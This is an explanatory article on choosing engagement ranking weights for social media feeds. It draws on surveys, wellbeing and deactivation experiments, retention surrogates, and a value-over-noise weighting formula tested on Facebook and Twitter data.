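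The researchers then simulated a feed ranked by what people said they wanted. They took each person's twenty or so tweets, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's selection, this feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility, and more happiness.

But it achieved the last two almost entirely by removing tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common as before. In a variant, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side. This greatly reduced such hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side, but it replaced part of the users' judgement with the researchers'.

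Unlike this simulation, a real platform would have to rely on predicted answers, which are much less accurate than real ones. But it could choose from thousands of posts, whereas the simulation had only twenty, and the engagement ranking had already picked half of those. Results from Instagram suggest that the supply of posts matters a great deal. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system that lets people describe their interests in words. The full system raised the share of new interests that received a matching video the same day by 33.5 percentage points. Searching for candidates accounted for 13.7 of those points and boosts in the ranking for only 8.7. The rest came from forcing a matching video to the top.

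### Inferring value from one button

Surveys interrupt people, so researchers at Twitter looked for a way to infer what users value from their ordinary actions. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* describes their method, which uses the "See less often" button as an anchor, the one action whose meaning the researchers assumed they knew. They applied the method to three days of notifications that recommended tweets, not to the main feed.

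A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a rarely used button can help estimate how often other actions indicate value. Suppose people value half of their notifications and press "See less often" on 1% of all notifications. Since the method assumes that they never press it on notifications they value, they must press it on 2% of the others. Suppose also that they press it on only 0.2% of the notifications they reply to. If replying doesn't itself affect how likely people are to press the button on an unwanted notification, then one in ten of the notifications they reply to is unwanted, and the probability that they value a notification they reply to is 0.9.

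That condition caused the team trouble because people often open a tweet to find out whether they dislike it, so they are more likely to press the button after a click. When the team left this connection out of the model, the estimated probability that a user valued a notification they had clicked on was 0.32, lower than the starting estimate of 0.5 used before any action was taken into account. With the connection included, the probability was 0.65 after a click, 0.84 after following a link and 0.93 after a reply.

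The method can also represent combinations of actions that a weighted sum can't. The probability of value was 0.91 when people opened a notification from their phone's home screen and then spent a long time on Twitter, but 0.64 when they clicked on one while already in the app and then stayed a long time, presumably because they would have stayed anyway. A weighted sum would add the same amount for the long stay in both cases.

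These figures depend on assumptions that the team could not test. For example, the team estimated how often people click on tweets they don't value by using notifications that Twitter had sent at random and assuming that nobody valued any of them. The order of the actions is therefore probably more reliable than the exact probabilities. The team had also considered using likes as an anchor, but people like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. The team recommended comparing the results with survey answers, but the only check it reported was whether the order of the actions was plausible.

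### Do the answers predict who comes back?

Most companies will give up engagement for better survey answers only if it helps them keep users. The evidence that it does is strongest for quality signals, which are scores that don't depend on who is viewing the post, such as a clickbait rating. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer of these signals. After a month the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than everyone else. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it recovered and was higher than in the comparison group after three months. A test of a few weeks would have led both companies to the wrong decision.

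Several platforms at the workshop reported that at least one of their survey prediction models was correlated with long-term retention, though others were not. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* noted in 2024 that there was no clear public evidence on this. Meta has since published two studies.

Bakhshi and colleagues compared three survey questions about recommended videos in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They asked separate groups whether a video was worth their time (76,263 answers), whether it matched their interests (58,872) and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it (63,708). The questions appeared at random, even after skipped videos. The researchers then tried to predict who would return the next day, first from behaviour and background alone and then with each answer added.

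| Information used | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| With match to interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| With likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Meta trained a model to predict the answers to it, leaving out neutral answers because they made the model worse. Meta then boosted videos with a predicted probability above 0.76, demoted those below 0.38, and left the other scores unchanged. In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (95% confidence interval 0.004% to 0.056%). Negative reactions changed more, as users reported 1.36% less content and tapped "not interested" 2.6% less often.

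The gain in visits is tiny beside the five-point gain in prediction. A likely explanation is that people who say they will return are loyal users who would return whatever the feed showed them. Writing about shopping searches at Alibaba, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026, *DCEO*) make the general point that a score can accurately predict a long-term outcome even if raising the score through ranking doesn't improve that outcome.

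Conversely, a person's answer about whether a video matched their interests barely predicted whether they would return the next day, yet Meta reports that retention improved when the Reels ranking used a model's predictions of those answers. One answer about one video is weak evidence about a person, but using the predictions in the ranking affects every video the person sees.

The Reels figures are generally larger. Users agreed with 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules of thumb picked as good matches for their interests. The survey model raised this precision to 63.2%. It also found 66.1% of the videos that users considered good matches, up from 45.4%. In A/B tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta gives no figure for the improvement in retention and no margins of error. The survey ratings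 are also a favorable test of the model, because it was built to predict answers to the same question.

Neither study followed users long enough to settle whether survey signals retain people over months. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence covers only next-day returns and a two-week experiment, and the examples from Facebook and YouTube show how much can change after that.

### Are answers any truer than behaviour?

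Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say. Milli and colleagues explain that stated preferences may fail to predict behaviour, and that people may give the answer they think the questioner wants. A user might say in a survey that she wants more science videos and then skip every one. The workshop's experience with wording supports this worry, because if a small change to a question changes the answer, it is hard to claim that the answer reflects a fixed preference.

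Some answers do predict behaviour. Asking people how likely they were to return improved Meta's predictions, even though the model already had 28 days of each person's activity. But this question has the least to do with value, since someone who wishes he could stop scrolling but can't might truthfully answer "very likely".

Users' behaviour gives mixed evidence of what they value. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow tended to match their stated values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with users' stated values.

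Likes and reposts also correlated with people's stated values, but replies hardly did. Among Democrats the correlation was 0.25 for likes, 0.41 for reposts and −0.07 for replies, and among Republicans it was 0.22, 0.28 and 0.06. A company that relies on behaviour still has to choose which behaviours to count, and these correlations are a reason to give replies less weight. The anchor method instead rated a reply as strong evidence of value, perhaps because people who enjoy arguing with a tweet seldom ask to see fewer like it.

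The evidence on replies is thin, however, because only about 65 of the 961 actions recorded from 149 people were replies. In a second study, Epstein and colleagues again found that the ranking amplified values at odds with those of Democrats, but for Republicans the correlation was slightly positive. They also say that nobody has yet tested whether X shows users more disagreeable posts because they reply to them.

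The harder part of the objection is whose judgement should count when the two conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than derive from data, that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. This assumption is persuasive for someone who regrets an evening spent scrolling, but less so for someone who tells a survey that silly videos are a waste of time and is happier for having watched them. People also aren't always more generous when they reflect, since the Twitter users kept the attacks on their opponents.

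Platforms can combine survey answers with engagement signals. On Reels, Meta adds the predicted survey answer to its value formula, where it gives some videos a modest boost and demotes others. But the answers don't show how many likes or how much watch time they should count for, so the company still has to decide how much engagement it would give up for a better predicted answer.

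## Measuring wellbeing itself

A survey about a post can measure whether someone was glad to have seen it, but not whether the feed as a whole has left them happier or less lonely. To measure that directly, a platform could ask people in both arms of an A/B test the same wellbeing questions and keep the weights that left people better off. Wellbeing would then be the objective metric, and nobody would have to decide how many likes a comment is worth. The main obstacle is that a change in ranking weights probably affects people's wellbeing very little compared with health, work, family and the news.

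### What the questionnaires ask

Researchers use "wellbeing" to mean several different things, and a feed could improve one while making another worse. For example, someone might laugh more often in the evenings but be less satisfied with how they spend that time.

| What it measures | Typical question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | How satisfied are you with your life overall? | 0 to 10 |
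| Mood | How much of the past four weeks did you feel happy, depressed or anxious? | Five, from "never" to "all of the time" |
| General wellbeing (the World Health Organization's WHO-5 index) | How often in the past two weeks did you feel cheerful, calm, active, rested, and interested in your daily life? | From "at no time" to "all of the time" |
| Loneliness | How often do you feel left out, isolated or short of company? | Three, from "hardly ever" to "often" |
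| Problematic use | How often in the past year have you tried and failed to cut down on social media? | Five, from "very rarely" to "very often" |

Life satisfaction usually changes slowly, because people rate their lives as a whole. Mood questions cover a few weeks, so they are more likely to detect the effect of a feed change during a test of ordinary length. Researchers express each effect in standard deviations of people's scores so they can compare results across scales.

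Problematic use has the strongest link with the other measures. Norboyeva, Sayimbetova and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-analysis of the relationship between social media addiction and psychological well-being*, combined 62 studies of 17,800 university students and found a correlation of −0.41 between addiction and wellbeing. But a typical addiction scale asks whether people use social media to forget their problems, which unhappy people have more reason to do. Some of the correlation therefore comes from the questions themselves, and some may come from unhappiness leading people to use their phones more. A feed team can't conclude that reducing problematic use would make people happier by a corresponding amount.

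### Does talking help and reading harm?

Facebook justified MSI with the idea that people benefit from interacting with one another and suffer from passive consumption. Some of the evidence came from a 2016 study by Moira Burke, a researcher at Facebook, and Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University. According to Carnegie Mellon, people took a monthly survey for three months. Burke and Kraut matched the answers with counts of what each person had done on Facebook in the month before. Following the same people over time let them check whether happier people simply used Facebook more.

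According to CHC's *Facebook Support Can Foster Feelings of Well-Being* (2016), receiving 60 comments from close friends in a month was associated with an improvement in wellbeing as large as those that accompany major life events. Likes and passive reading made no difference. The study supported only half of Facebook's idea, because it didn't find that reading was harmful. An earlier paper by the same two researchers had found slight harm. Facebook's *Online or offline connecting with close friends improves well being* (2016) reports that negative mood rose by about 1% among people who read more stories about acquaintances, while their other wellbeing outcomes didn't change. It describes the effects as "all pretty small".

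Neither result came from an experiment that randomly assigned people to get more comments. Someone who starts going out more may feel better and also give friends more to comment on.

Later reviews found little support for a general rule that active use goes with higher wellbeing and passive use with lower. *The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being* (Valkenburg and colleagues, 2022) covered 40 survey studies that reported 172 associations. Most of the studies did not find this pattern. *Are active and passive social media use related to mental health* (Godard and Holtzman, 2023) combined 897 results from 141 studies with about 145,000 participants. Most of the correlations were weaker than 0.10, so the type of use accounted for less than 1% of the differences between people.

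The results are weak partly because researchers disagree about what counts as active use. The 40 studies in the 2022 review defined active and passive use in 36 different ways. *Social media use and well-being* (2022), a review of 27 earlier reviews, found that meta-analyses reached different conclusions about both kinds of use even when they should have drawn on the same evidence.

The categories of active and passive use are also too broad. Active use includes both congratulating a friend and insulting a stranger, and passive use includes both reading a sister's good news and envying a former classmate's holiday. Valkenburg and colleagues recommend that future studies consider what the content is like, who sent it and who receives it. Godard and Holtzman found that passive use was associated with worse emotional outcomes in general feeds but not in groups, and that results varied with age.

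MSI's multipliers for closeness fit Burke and Kraut's finding about close friends, but MSI does not account for what people write, which is a problem. The research gives much more support to weighting kind, substantial comments from people close to the user than to counting comments in general.

### What happens when people leave

Experiments can avoid the problem of happier people behaving differently. In the simplest kind, researchers pay a random group to stop using a platform. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) describes such an experiment on Facebook, run in the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. About 1,600 people completed the study, and those who left Facebook scored about 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of wellbeing.

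*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger version that two members of that team then ran with Meta before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Everyone therefore knew the study was about deactivation, which made it less likely that one group would give the answers it thought the researchers wanted. Participants then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the past four weeks.

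| Improvement, in standard deviations | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Happier | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Less depressed | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Less anxious | 0.028 | 0.024 |

The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain, because it is not statistically significant once the researchers adjust for the 61 main outcomes they tested across the project. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the effect is equivalent to about 4 people in 100 moving one step up the scale, such as from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". For comparison, Allcott and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 standard deviations.

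A feed team that looks only at averages could miss a larger effect on some people. Leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 standard deviations for women aged 18 to 24, and by less than half as much for everyone else. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and people who agree to leave a platform for money may differ from those who don't. Seven earlier experiments had found improvements between 0.02 and 0.47 standard deviations, averaging 0.11. The two extremes came from studies of 151 and 140 people, too few to measure effects of this size with any precision.

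Meta also ran a study called Project Mercury in 2020. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), internal documents record that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. US school districts suing Meta allege that the company ended the research because it disliked the findings. The American Bazaar reports that Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. Neither account gives the size of the effect, so the dispute adds little to the published estimates.

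These experiments help a feed team estimate how much a change in weights might affect wellbeing. If five extra weeks without Facebook improve mood by 0.06 standard deviations, multiplying predicted comments by 10 instead of 15 will probably do much less. But 0.06 is not a strict upper limit, because people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it there. The comparison was therefore mostly between Facebook or Instagram and other apps, and a feed much better than any of these apps could in principle improve wellbeing by more.

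Allcott and colleagues also used their data to test the methods that most research on the subject relies on. Setting aside the random assignment, they compared heavy users with light ones, and the same people at different times. The estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions, and sometimes suggested harm where the experiment found benefit, or the reverse. A platform that used its logs to learn which actions make people happy would risk the same errors.

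### Changing the ranking instead

Few trials have changed how a feed ranks posts and then measured wellbeing. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) did so without the platforms' help in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They recruited 9,386 Americans who installed a browser extension that could rearrange, remove or add posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. For about six months around the 2024 presidential election, a control group kept the platforms' own ranking and the other participants each got one of five alternatives. One alternative raised posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning and lowered insults and outrage. Another added articles from reliable news sources.

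Participants answered the WHO-5 questions at the start, before the election and before the inauguration in January. Across the five alternatives, wellbeing changed by −0.003 standard deviations (standard error 0.019, 95% confidence interval about −0.040 to +0.034). A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the interval includes a benefit more than half as large as that of leaving Facebook, and a harm of similar size.

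Participants also had little exposure to the experimental rankings, because the extension worked only on desktop computers, where they spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms combined. In the deactivation study, people in the Facebook control group whose phones the researchers tracked spent about 51 minutes a day in the Facebook app. The same rankings might have had a larger effect if they had been applied on phones.

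Questions about the platforms themselves were more sensitive measures. Participants reported whether in the past two weeks they had felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, had a bad experience or seen something bad for the world. An index of these answers fell by a statistically significant 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the ranking that added news and another that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly, and time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day. Wellbeing scores reflected none of these changes, so a company tracking only those scores and time on X would have missed the worse experiences.

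### How many answers a test needs

The number of answers a test needs depends on the size of the effect it should be able to find. With n answers in each arm, the standard error of the difference between two arms is √(2/n) standard deviations. For a test at the usual 5% level to count a result as significant, the estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. But estimates vary around the true effect, so a true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass only half the time. For it to pass 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, it must be another 0.84 standard errors away from zero. If d is the true effect in standard deviations, then

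d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

and therefore n ≈ 16/d². The last column below assumes that 2% of users reply to the survey.

| True effect (standard deviations) | Answers per arm | Users per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06, as for leaving Facebook | 4,400 | 220,000 |
| 0.03 | 18,000 | 890,000 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 | 8 million |
| 0.005 | 640,000 | 32 million |

By the same reasoning, Stray and colleagues could reliably detect only effects of about 0.053 standard deviations or more, 2.8 times their standard error. Their rankings changed the feed far more than a typical change of weights does. Two of the rankings moved each post by an average of 30% of the length of the list.

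Nobody knows the true effect of an ordinary weight change, but 0.005 seems a reasonable guess. Testing ten sets of weights would then require showing a wellbeing survey to 320 million users. Yet an effect this small could still matter. If it scales with the Facebook result, about 4 people in 1,000 would move one step up the mood scale, or 4 million people on a platform with a billion users.

A platform could reduce the number of answers it needs by also surveying people before the test and adjusting for their earlier scores. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, this roughly halves the number. But people then have to reply twice, and if only half of those who answer the first survey answer the second, the platform must survey as many users as before.

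Even 640,000 answers per arm would not guarantee a correct result, because new weights can change who replies. In the deactivation study, Republicans scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on the mood index than Democrats with similar backgrounds. If the new weights raised the share of Republicans among respondents by one percentage point, average wellbeing would appear to rise by about 0.005 standard deviations even if nobody felt better. As with surveys about posts, a platform can correct for changes in who replies only using traits it records.

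Wellbeing is therefore a poor objective for choosing between similar sets of weights, but it is more useful for comparing very different feeds. For example, a platform could keep 900,000 people on last year's ranking and compare them with 900,000 on the current one. This would probably detect a combined effect of 0.03 standard deviations, but it would not show which of the year's changes caused it.

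### Standing in for a slow outcome

When an outcome is too slow or too noisy to measure in every test, researchers often use a surrogate, a proxy that responds sooner. Doctors judge a blood-pressure drug by blood pressure, for example, because strokes may take years to occur. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out the standard condition for a valid surrogate, which is that the treatment's whole effect on the outcome must pass through it. Once researchers know a person's value on the surrogate, also knowing which treatment the person received should not help them predict the outcome.

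In the simplest case, where the effects add up, the condition can be written as an equation:

total effect = a × b + c

Here a is the effect of the new weights on the surrogate, b is the effect of one unit of the surrogate on wellbeing, and c is the effect of the new weights on wellbeing that doesn't pass through the surrogate. A short test measures a. If the company knows b from earlier research and c is zero, it can calculate the effect on wellbeing without waiting.

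Suppose a heavier comment weight increases the comments people receive by 0.1 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of comments improves wellbeing by 0.05 (all these numbers are invented). The surrogate then predicts an improvement of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. If the same weight also puts more quarrels in the feed, and reading them lowers wellbeing by 0.008, the true effect is 0.005 − 0.008 = −0.003. A company relying on the surrogate would therefore adopt a change that makes people slightly worse off.

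The value of b can also be wrong. Burke and Kraut's estimate concerned comments from close friends, but a new weight may mostly produce comments from strangers. The correlation behind b may also be due to some other cause, in which case increasing the surrogate does nothing for wellbeing. The only sure check is to measure the surrogate and the slow outcome together in long experiments, but for wellbeing these face the same sample size problem as before.

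### Retention as the long-run outcome

Companies usually avoid this problem by choosing a long-run outcome that they can record for every user. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images, uses retention this way. The team took people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks and looked for behaviour that predicted which of them would be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of them became that active.

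The resulting model was only moderately accurate. Given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, it would correctly tell which was which 65 to 70% of the time. Saving images and exploring related ones were good signs. Clicking on a larger share of the images they saw than was usual for them was a bad sign, perhaps because people who click on a lot of images without saving any haven't found what they wanted. Before the team adjusted for images seen and for each person's usual rate, clicking on many images had seemed to be a good sign.

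Pinterest's first attempt to use one of these signals shows how a surrogate can fail. People who open an image and close it within a second have usually lost interest, so the team lowered the ranking of images likely to be closed that quickly. The main feed's metrics improved, but longer measurement showed that engagement and retention were getting worse among less active users and that the change was drawing activity from other parts of the app. In terms of the equation, some of the effect bypassed the surrogate. The team then shortened the limit to half a second for less active users and adjusted the weight. In a month-long test, total time spent rose by 0.35%, people hid and reported fewer images, and the numbers of active users moved in the right direction for both groups.

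The second version succeeded by Pinterest's standard, but nobody in the study was asked how they felt. This matters because high retention doesn't show that a product makes people feel better. Before the deactivation experiment, about 90% of participants used Facebook or Instagram on any given day. The control group returned to about 90% after its week away, yet people who stayed away for longer reported feeling slightly better.

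Sunstein (2026) offers one explanation in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, arguing that many people use social media because other people do, and that many would be better off if everyone used it less. A student whose friends arrange everything on Instagram has good reason to open it every day, even if she wishes none of them used it. Her daily use shows that she would be worse off if she alone left, but not that she is better off than if Instagram didn't exist.

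Use can rise even when a company is trying to reduce it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that wanted people to go to bed earlier. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest, for a random group of users. During the campaign week, late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues conclude that the ranking system learned from the campaign that these users liked celebrity videos and kept showing them more. The researchers did not measure sleep or mood, but a team aiming to increase retention would have had good reason to keep the campaign running.

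## Setting first weights from value, noise and ease of gaming

A platform can't test every possible set of ranking weights. Twitter's 2023 formula had ten weights, nine of which could vary independently, because only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts. Testing three values for each of the nine would take 3⁹ = 19,683 arms. With 500,000 users per arm for a week, as in the earlier A/B test example, the experiment would need nearly ten billion users.

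*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) notes that employees usually pick weights using A/B tests, surveys and their own judgement. A good first guess lets them limit their tests to a small range of promising weights. The paper proposes basing that guess on three properties of each action: how well it indicates value, how noisy predictions of it are, and how hard it is for content creators to manipulate.

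### Two producers and one user

In the paper's model, two producers, such as two publishers, each have one post, and the platform decides which one a user sees first. On reflection, the user would value one post more than the other, but the platform can't observe this. It has only its predictions of what the user will do. The model treats the prediction for action j on a post as a sum of four parts:

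yⱼ = v + bⱼ + ξⱼ + eⱼ

- v is the post's value to the user.
- bⱼ is a bias, meaning how much more or less the user tends to take action j on this post than its value alone would suggest.
- ξⱼ is noise, the error that comes from training the prediction model on limited data.
- eⱼ is the producer's effort to get more of action j without improving the post, for example by writing a misleading headline.

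An action's value-faithfulness is the average difference between the model's predictions of that action for the better post and the worse one, before any manipulation. People click on good and bad posts alike but mostly "like" the good ones, so likes are more value-faithful than clicks. An action's variance measures how much these predictions would change if the platform trained its model on a different sample of data. Its strategy-robustness, aⱼ, measures how hard the action is to manipulate. An effort of eⱼ to manipulate it subtracts ½aⱼeⱼ² from the producer's payoff.

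### Dividing value by noise

Leave manipulation aside for now. The better post's score is higher on average, by the sum of each weight times that action's value-faithfulness. But noise in the predictions can reverse the order. The best weights for the user make the average lead as large as possible compared with its standard deviation, and Milli and colleagues prove that these weights are proportional to

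value-faithfulness / variance

Raising one weight slightly increases the average lead in proportion to the action's value-faithfulness, and increases the variance of the lead in proportion to the action's own variance times its current weight. If one action added more lead per unit of added variance than another, moving weight towards it would improve the ranking. At the best weights, value-faithfulness divided by (weight × variance) must therefore be the same for every action, which gives the formula.

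Suppose action A has a value-faithfulness of 0.8 and a variance of 0.4, and action B has 0.5 and 0.1. Dividing faithfulness by variance gives weights of 2 for A and 5 for B, or 0.29 and 0.71 after scaling them to add up to 1. The less faithful action gets two and a half times as much weight because its predictions are much more reliable.

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Average lead | Standard deviation of the lead | Better post ranks first |
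|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 81% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 87% |
| 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 88% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 90% |
| 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 92% |

The third row sets weights in proportion to value-faithfulness and ignores noise, which does worse than weighting the two actions equally. The table also shows that a first guess needn't be exact, since any weight on B between about 1.5 and 4.5 times the weight on A comes within one percentage point of the best result.

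The formula assumes that errors in different predictions are independent. This is doubtful when one neural network makes all the predictions, since a network that overestimates a post's chance of being liked may also overestimate its chance of being shared.

A feed also ranks more than two posts. Milli and colleagues simulated longer lists in which users could click on a post or recommend it. The formula came close to the best possible weights when all the valued posts had the same average predictions, but not when the averages varied from post to post. This is probably because differences between valued posts act like extra noise, which the formula leaves out.

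### Who pays for gaming

Once producers know which actions count, they have a reason to manipulate them. In the model, two producers each want to rank first but would rather not spend effort on it. A small rise in score improves either producer's chances by the same amount, because any chance one gains is lost by the other. Effort is also equally burdensome for both, so they make the same effort. Both scores rise equally, and the order of the posts doesn't change.

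The user therefore sees the better post first as often as before, and the best weights for the user don't depend on how easy an action is to game. The producers are worse off, because each spends effort that doesn't improve its ranking but would rank lower if it stopped.

In the example above, suppose B is four times easier to manipulate than A (aⱼ is 0.25 for B and 1 for A). If ranking first is worth 1 to a producer, the two producers earn an average of 0.5 each before expenses. With the weights that are best for the user, each spends 0.13 of that 0.5 on manipulation. Putting all the weight on A would cut this spending to about 0.04, but the better post would rank first only 81% of the time instead of 92%, so a platform that cares about both producers and users has to compromise.

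Producers waste the most effort on manipulation when the ranking is moderately noisy. They waste little when it is nearly random, or when it is so accurate that a small manipulation can't change the order.

The conclusion that gaming doesn't hurt users depends on both producers being able to manipulate engagement equally easily. If the producer of the worse post is better at writing misleading headlines, their efforts no longer cancel out, and users too would benefit from more weight on actions that are hard to game.

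The conclusion also assumes that effort doesn't change a post's value, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that it would fail if effort improved posts. A publisher that wants more long comments, for example, might research its articles more thoroughly. Users would benefit from that work, so the platform should give extra weight to actions that encourage it. Effort can also make posts worse, as when a publisher splits an article into ten pages to get more clicks.

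Ease of gaming is the hardest of the three properties to measure, because producers take time to adapt and to learn tricks from one another. Milli and colleagues suggest relying on knowledge of the field and on what producers report. When YouTube switched to watch time, for instance, it warned that many tactics it had heard about from creators, such as making videos shorter, might backfire.

A platform can also keep counting an action that is easy to game but stop rewarding posts that abuse it. X labels posts that push people to reply, and its code describes a rule that ignores predicted replies when ranking those posts. When Mick read the code in December 2026, one switch was missing from the public version, so he couldn't confirm that the rule was in force.

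### A test on links shared on Facebook

Milli and colleagues tested the formula on a dataset of about 70 million links shared publicly on Facebook. The dataset includes each link's number of views and reactions by age, gender and political leaning. They used the six reactions Facebook offered (like, love, haha, wow, sorry and angry). They estimated weights from one month of 2017 and used them to rank the next month's links, in the same order for all users. They included only links with at least 100,000 views that month, which accounted for 90% of all views.

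The formula needs a measure of value, which the data don't contain. The researchers assumed that a person who reacts to a link with "love" values it. They used the correlation between "love" and each of the other reactions as that reaction's value-faithfulness. To get a link's total value, they multiplied the number of reactions of each kind by that reaction's value-faithfulness and added the results. To estimate noise, they resampled the data repeatedly and measured how much each reaction's estimated rate varied.

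| Set of weights | How the researchers set it | Reactions with the most weight |
|---|---|---|
| User-optimal | Value-faithfulness divided by variance | Love and wow |
| Faithfulness only | Value-faithfulness alone | Love and like |
| Facebook's | 1 for a like, 5 for any other reaction | The five emoji reactions, equally |

The links that the user-optimal weights put at the top had the highest total value, contained the least misinformation according to Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and came from the websites that experts rated highest for qualities such as accuracy and transparency. The researchers had not designed the weights to improve the last two outcomes.

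The result for user value depends heavily on using "love" as a stand-in for it. That choice determines two of the three sets of weights and also the measure used to evaluate them, so a different stand-in would have changed both. People who are glad to have read about an earthquake will probably press "sorry", which counts only as far as it correlates with "love". Popularity also affects the correlations, because a link that more people see tends to get more reactions of every kind. This may be part of the reason likes seem to track user value.

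The advantage over the faithfulness-only weights is more informative, since both sets rely on "love" and differ only in the correction for noise. This comparison is still imperfect, because the scores use reactions per view while total value counts all reactions, so weights can do well by favouring links that many people saw. Some of the noise was also artificial, because Facebook had added random errors to the counts to protect privacy, with a standard deviation of 22 for likes and 10 for each emoji reaction. A platform working with exact counts might find likes less noisy and give them more weight.

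The results for misinformation and website quality are stronger evidence because they come from fact-checkers and experts. They suggest that "love" is a reasonable guide to the quality of news links. They don't show that people were happier with what they read, and nobody was shown the new rankings.

### Twitter's equal contributions

According to Twitter's documentation, as quoted in the web guide *Engagement Weight Calculator*, the company originally chose weights so that each action would contribute about equally to the average engagement score, and later adjusted them to improve its metrics. The original rule needs no estimate of each action's value. In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish the formula for its engagement score, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

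Under this rule, the weight on an action is inversely proportional to how often people take it. If likes are 27 times as common as replies, a predicted reply gets 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The table shows how common likes would have to be for the published weights to follow the rule exactly. The first four weights come from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, the fifth from Social Media Today, and the last from helloai, in *X just open sourced its algorithm*.

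| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Likes per action under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2 |
| Opening a profile from the tweet | 12 | 24 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 27 |
| Reply that the tweet's author engages with | 75 | 150 |
| Report | −369 | 738 |

Twitter had already moved away from the rule by then. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reported that the first version Twitter published gave a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet. Twitter soon cut this to 13.5 times. Replies can hardly have become twice as common in that time, so the change must have had another reason.

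The 2026 weights don't fit the rule exactly either, although X still gives rarity as a reason for large weights. The Russian-language article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) relays X's explanation that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. The weight on a report is only 468 times the size of the weight on a like, so reports lower the average score by less than half as much as likes raise it.

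Making each action contribute equally to the score is a sensible way to keep common actions from outweighing rare ones, but it doesn't give the actions equal influence over the order of posts. An action influences the order only to the extent that its predictions differ between posts. If every post had the same predicted chance of a reply, replies would add the same amount to every score and leave the order unchanged.

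A bigger problem is that the rule leaves out value, except that someone decided reports should count against a post. Replies get a large weight only because they are rare. Michael Bernstein, senior author on Epstein and colleagues' study of X, explains in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat both as a desire for more. If replies are as weakly related to users' values as the X study found, Milli and colleagues' formula would give them a weight near zero. The earlier study of Twitter notifications would support a much larger weight.

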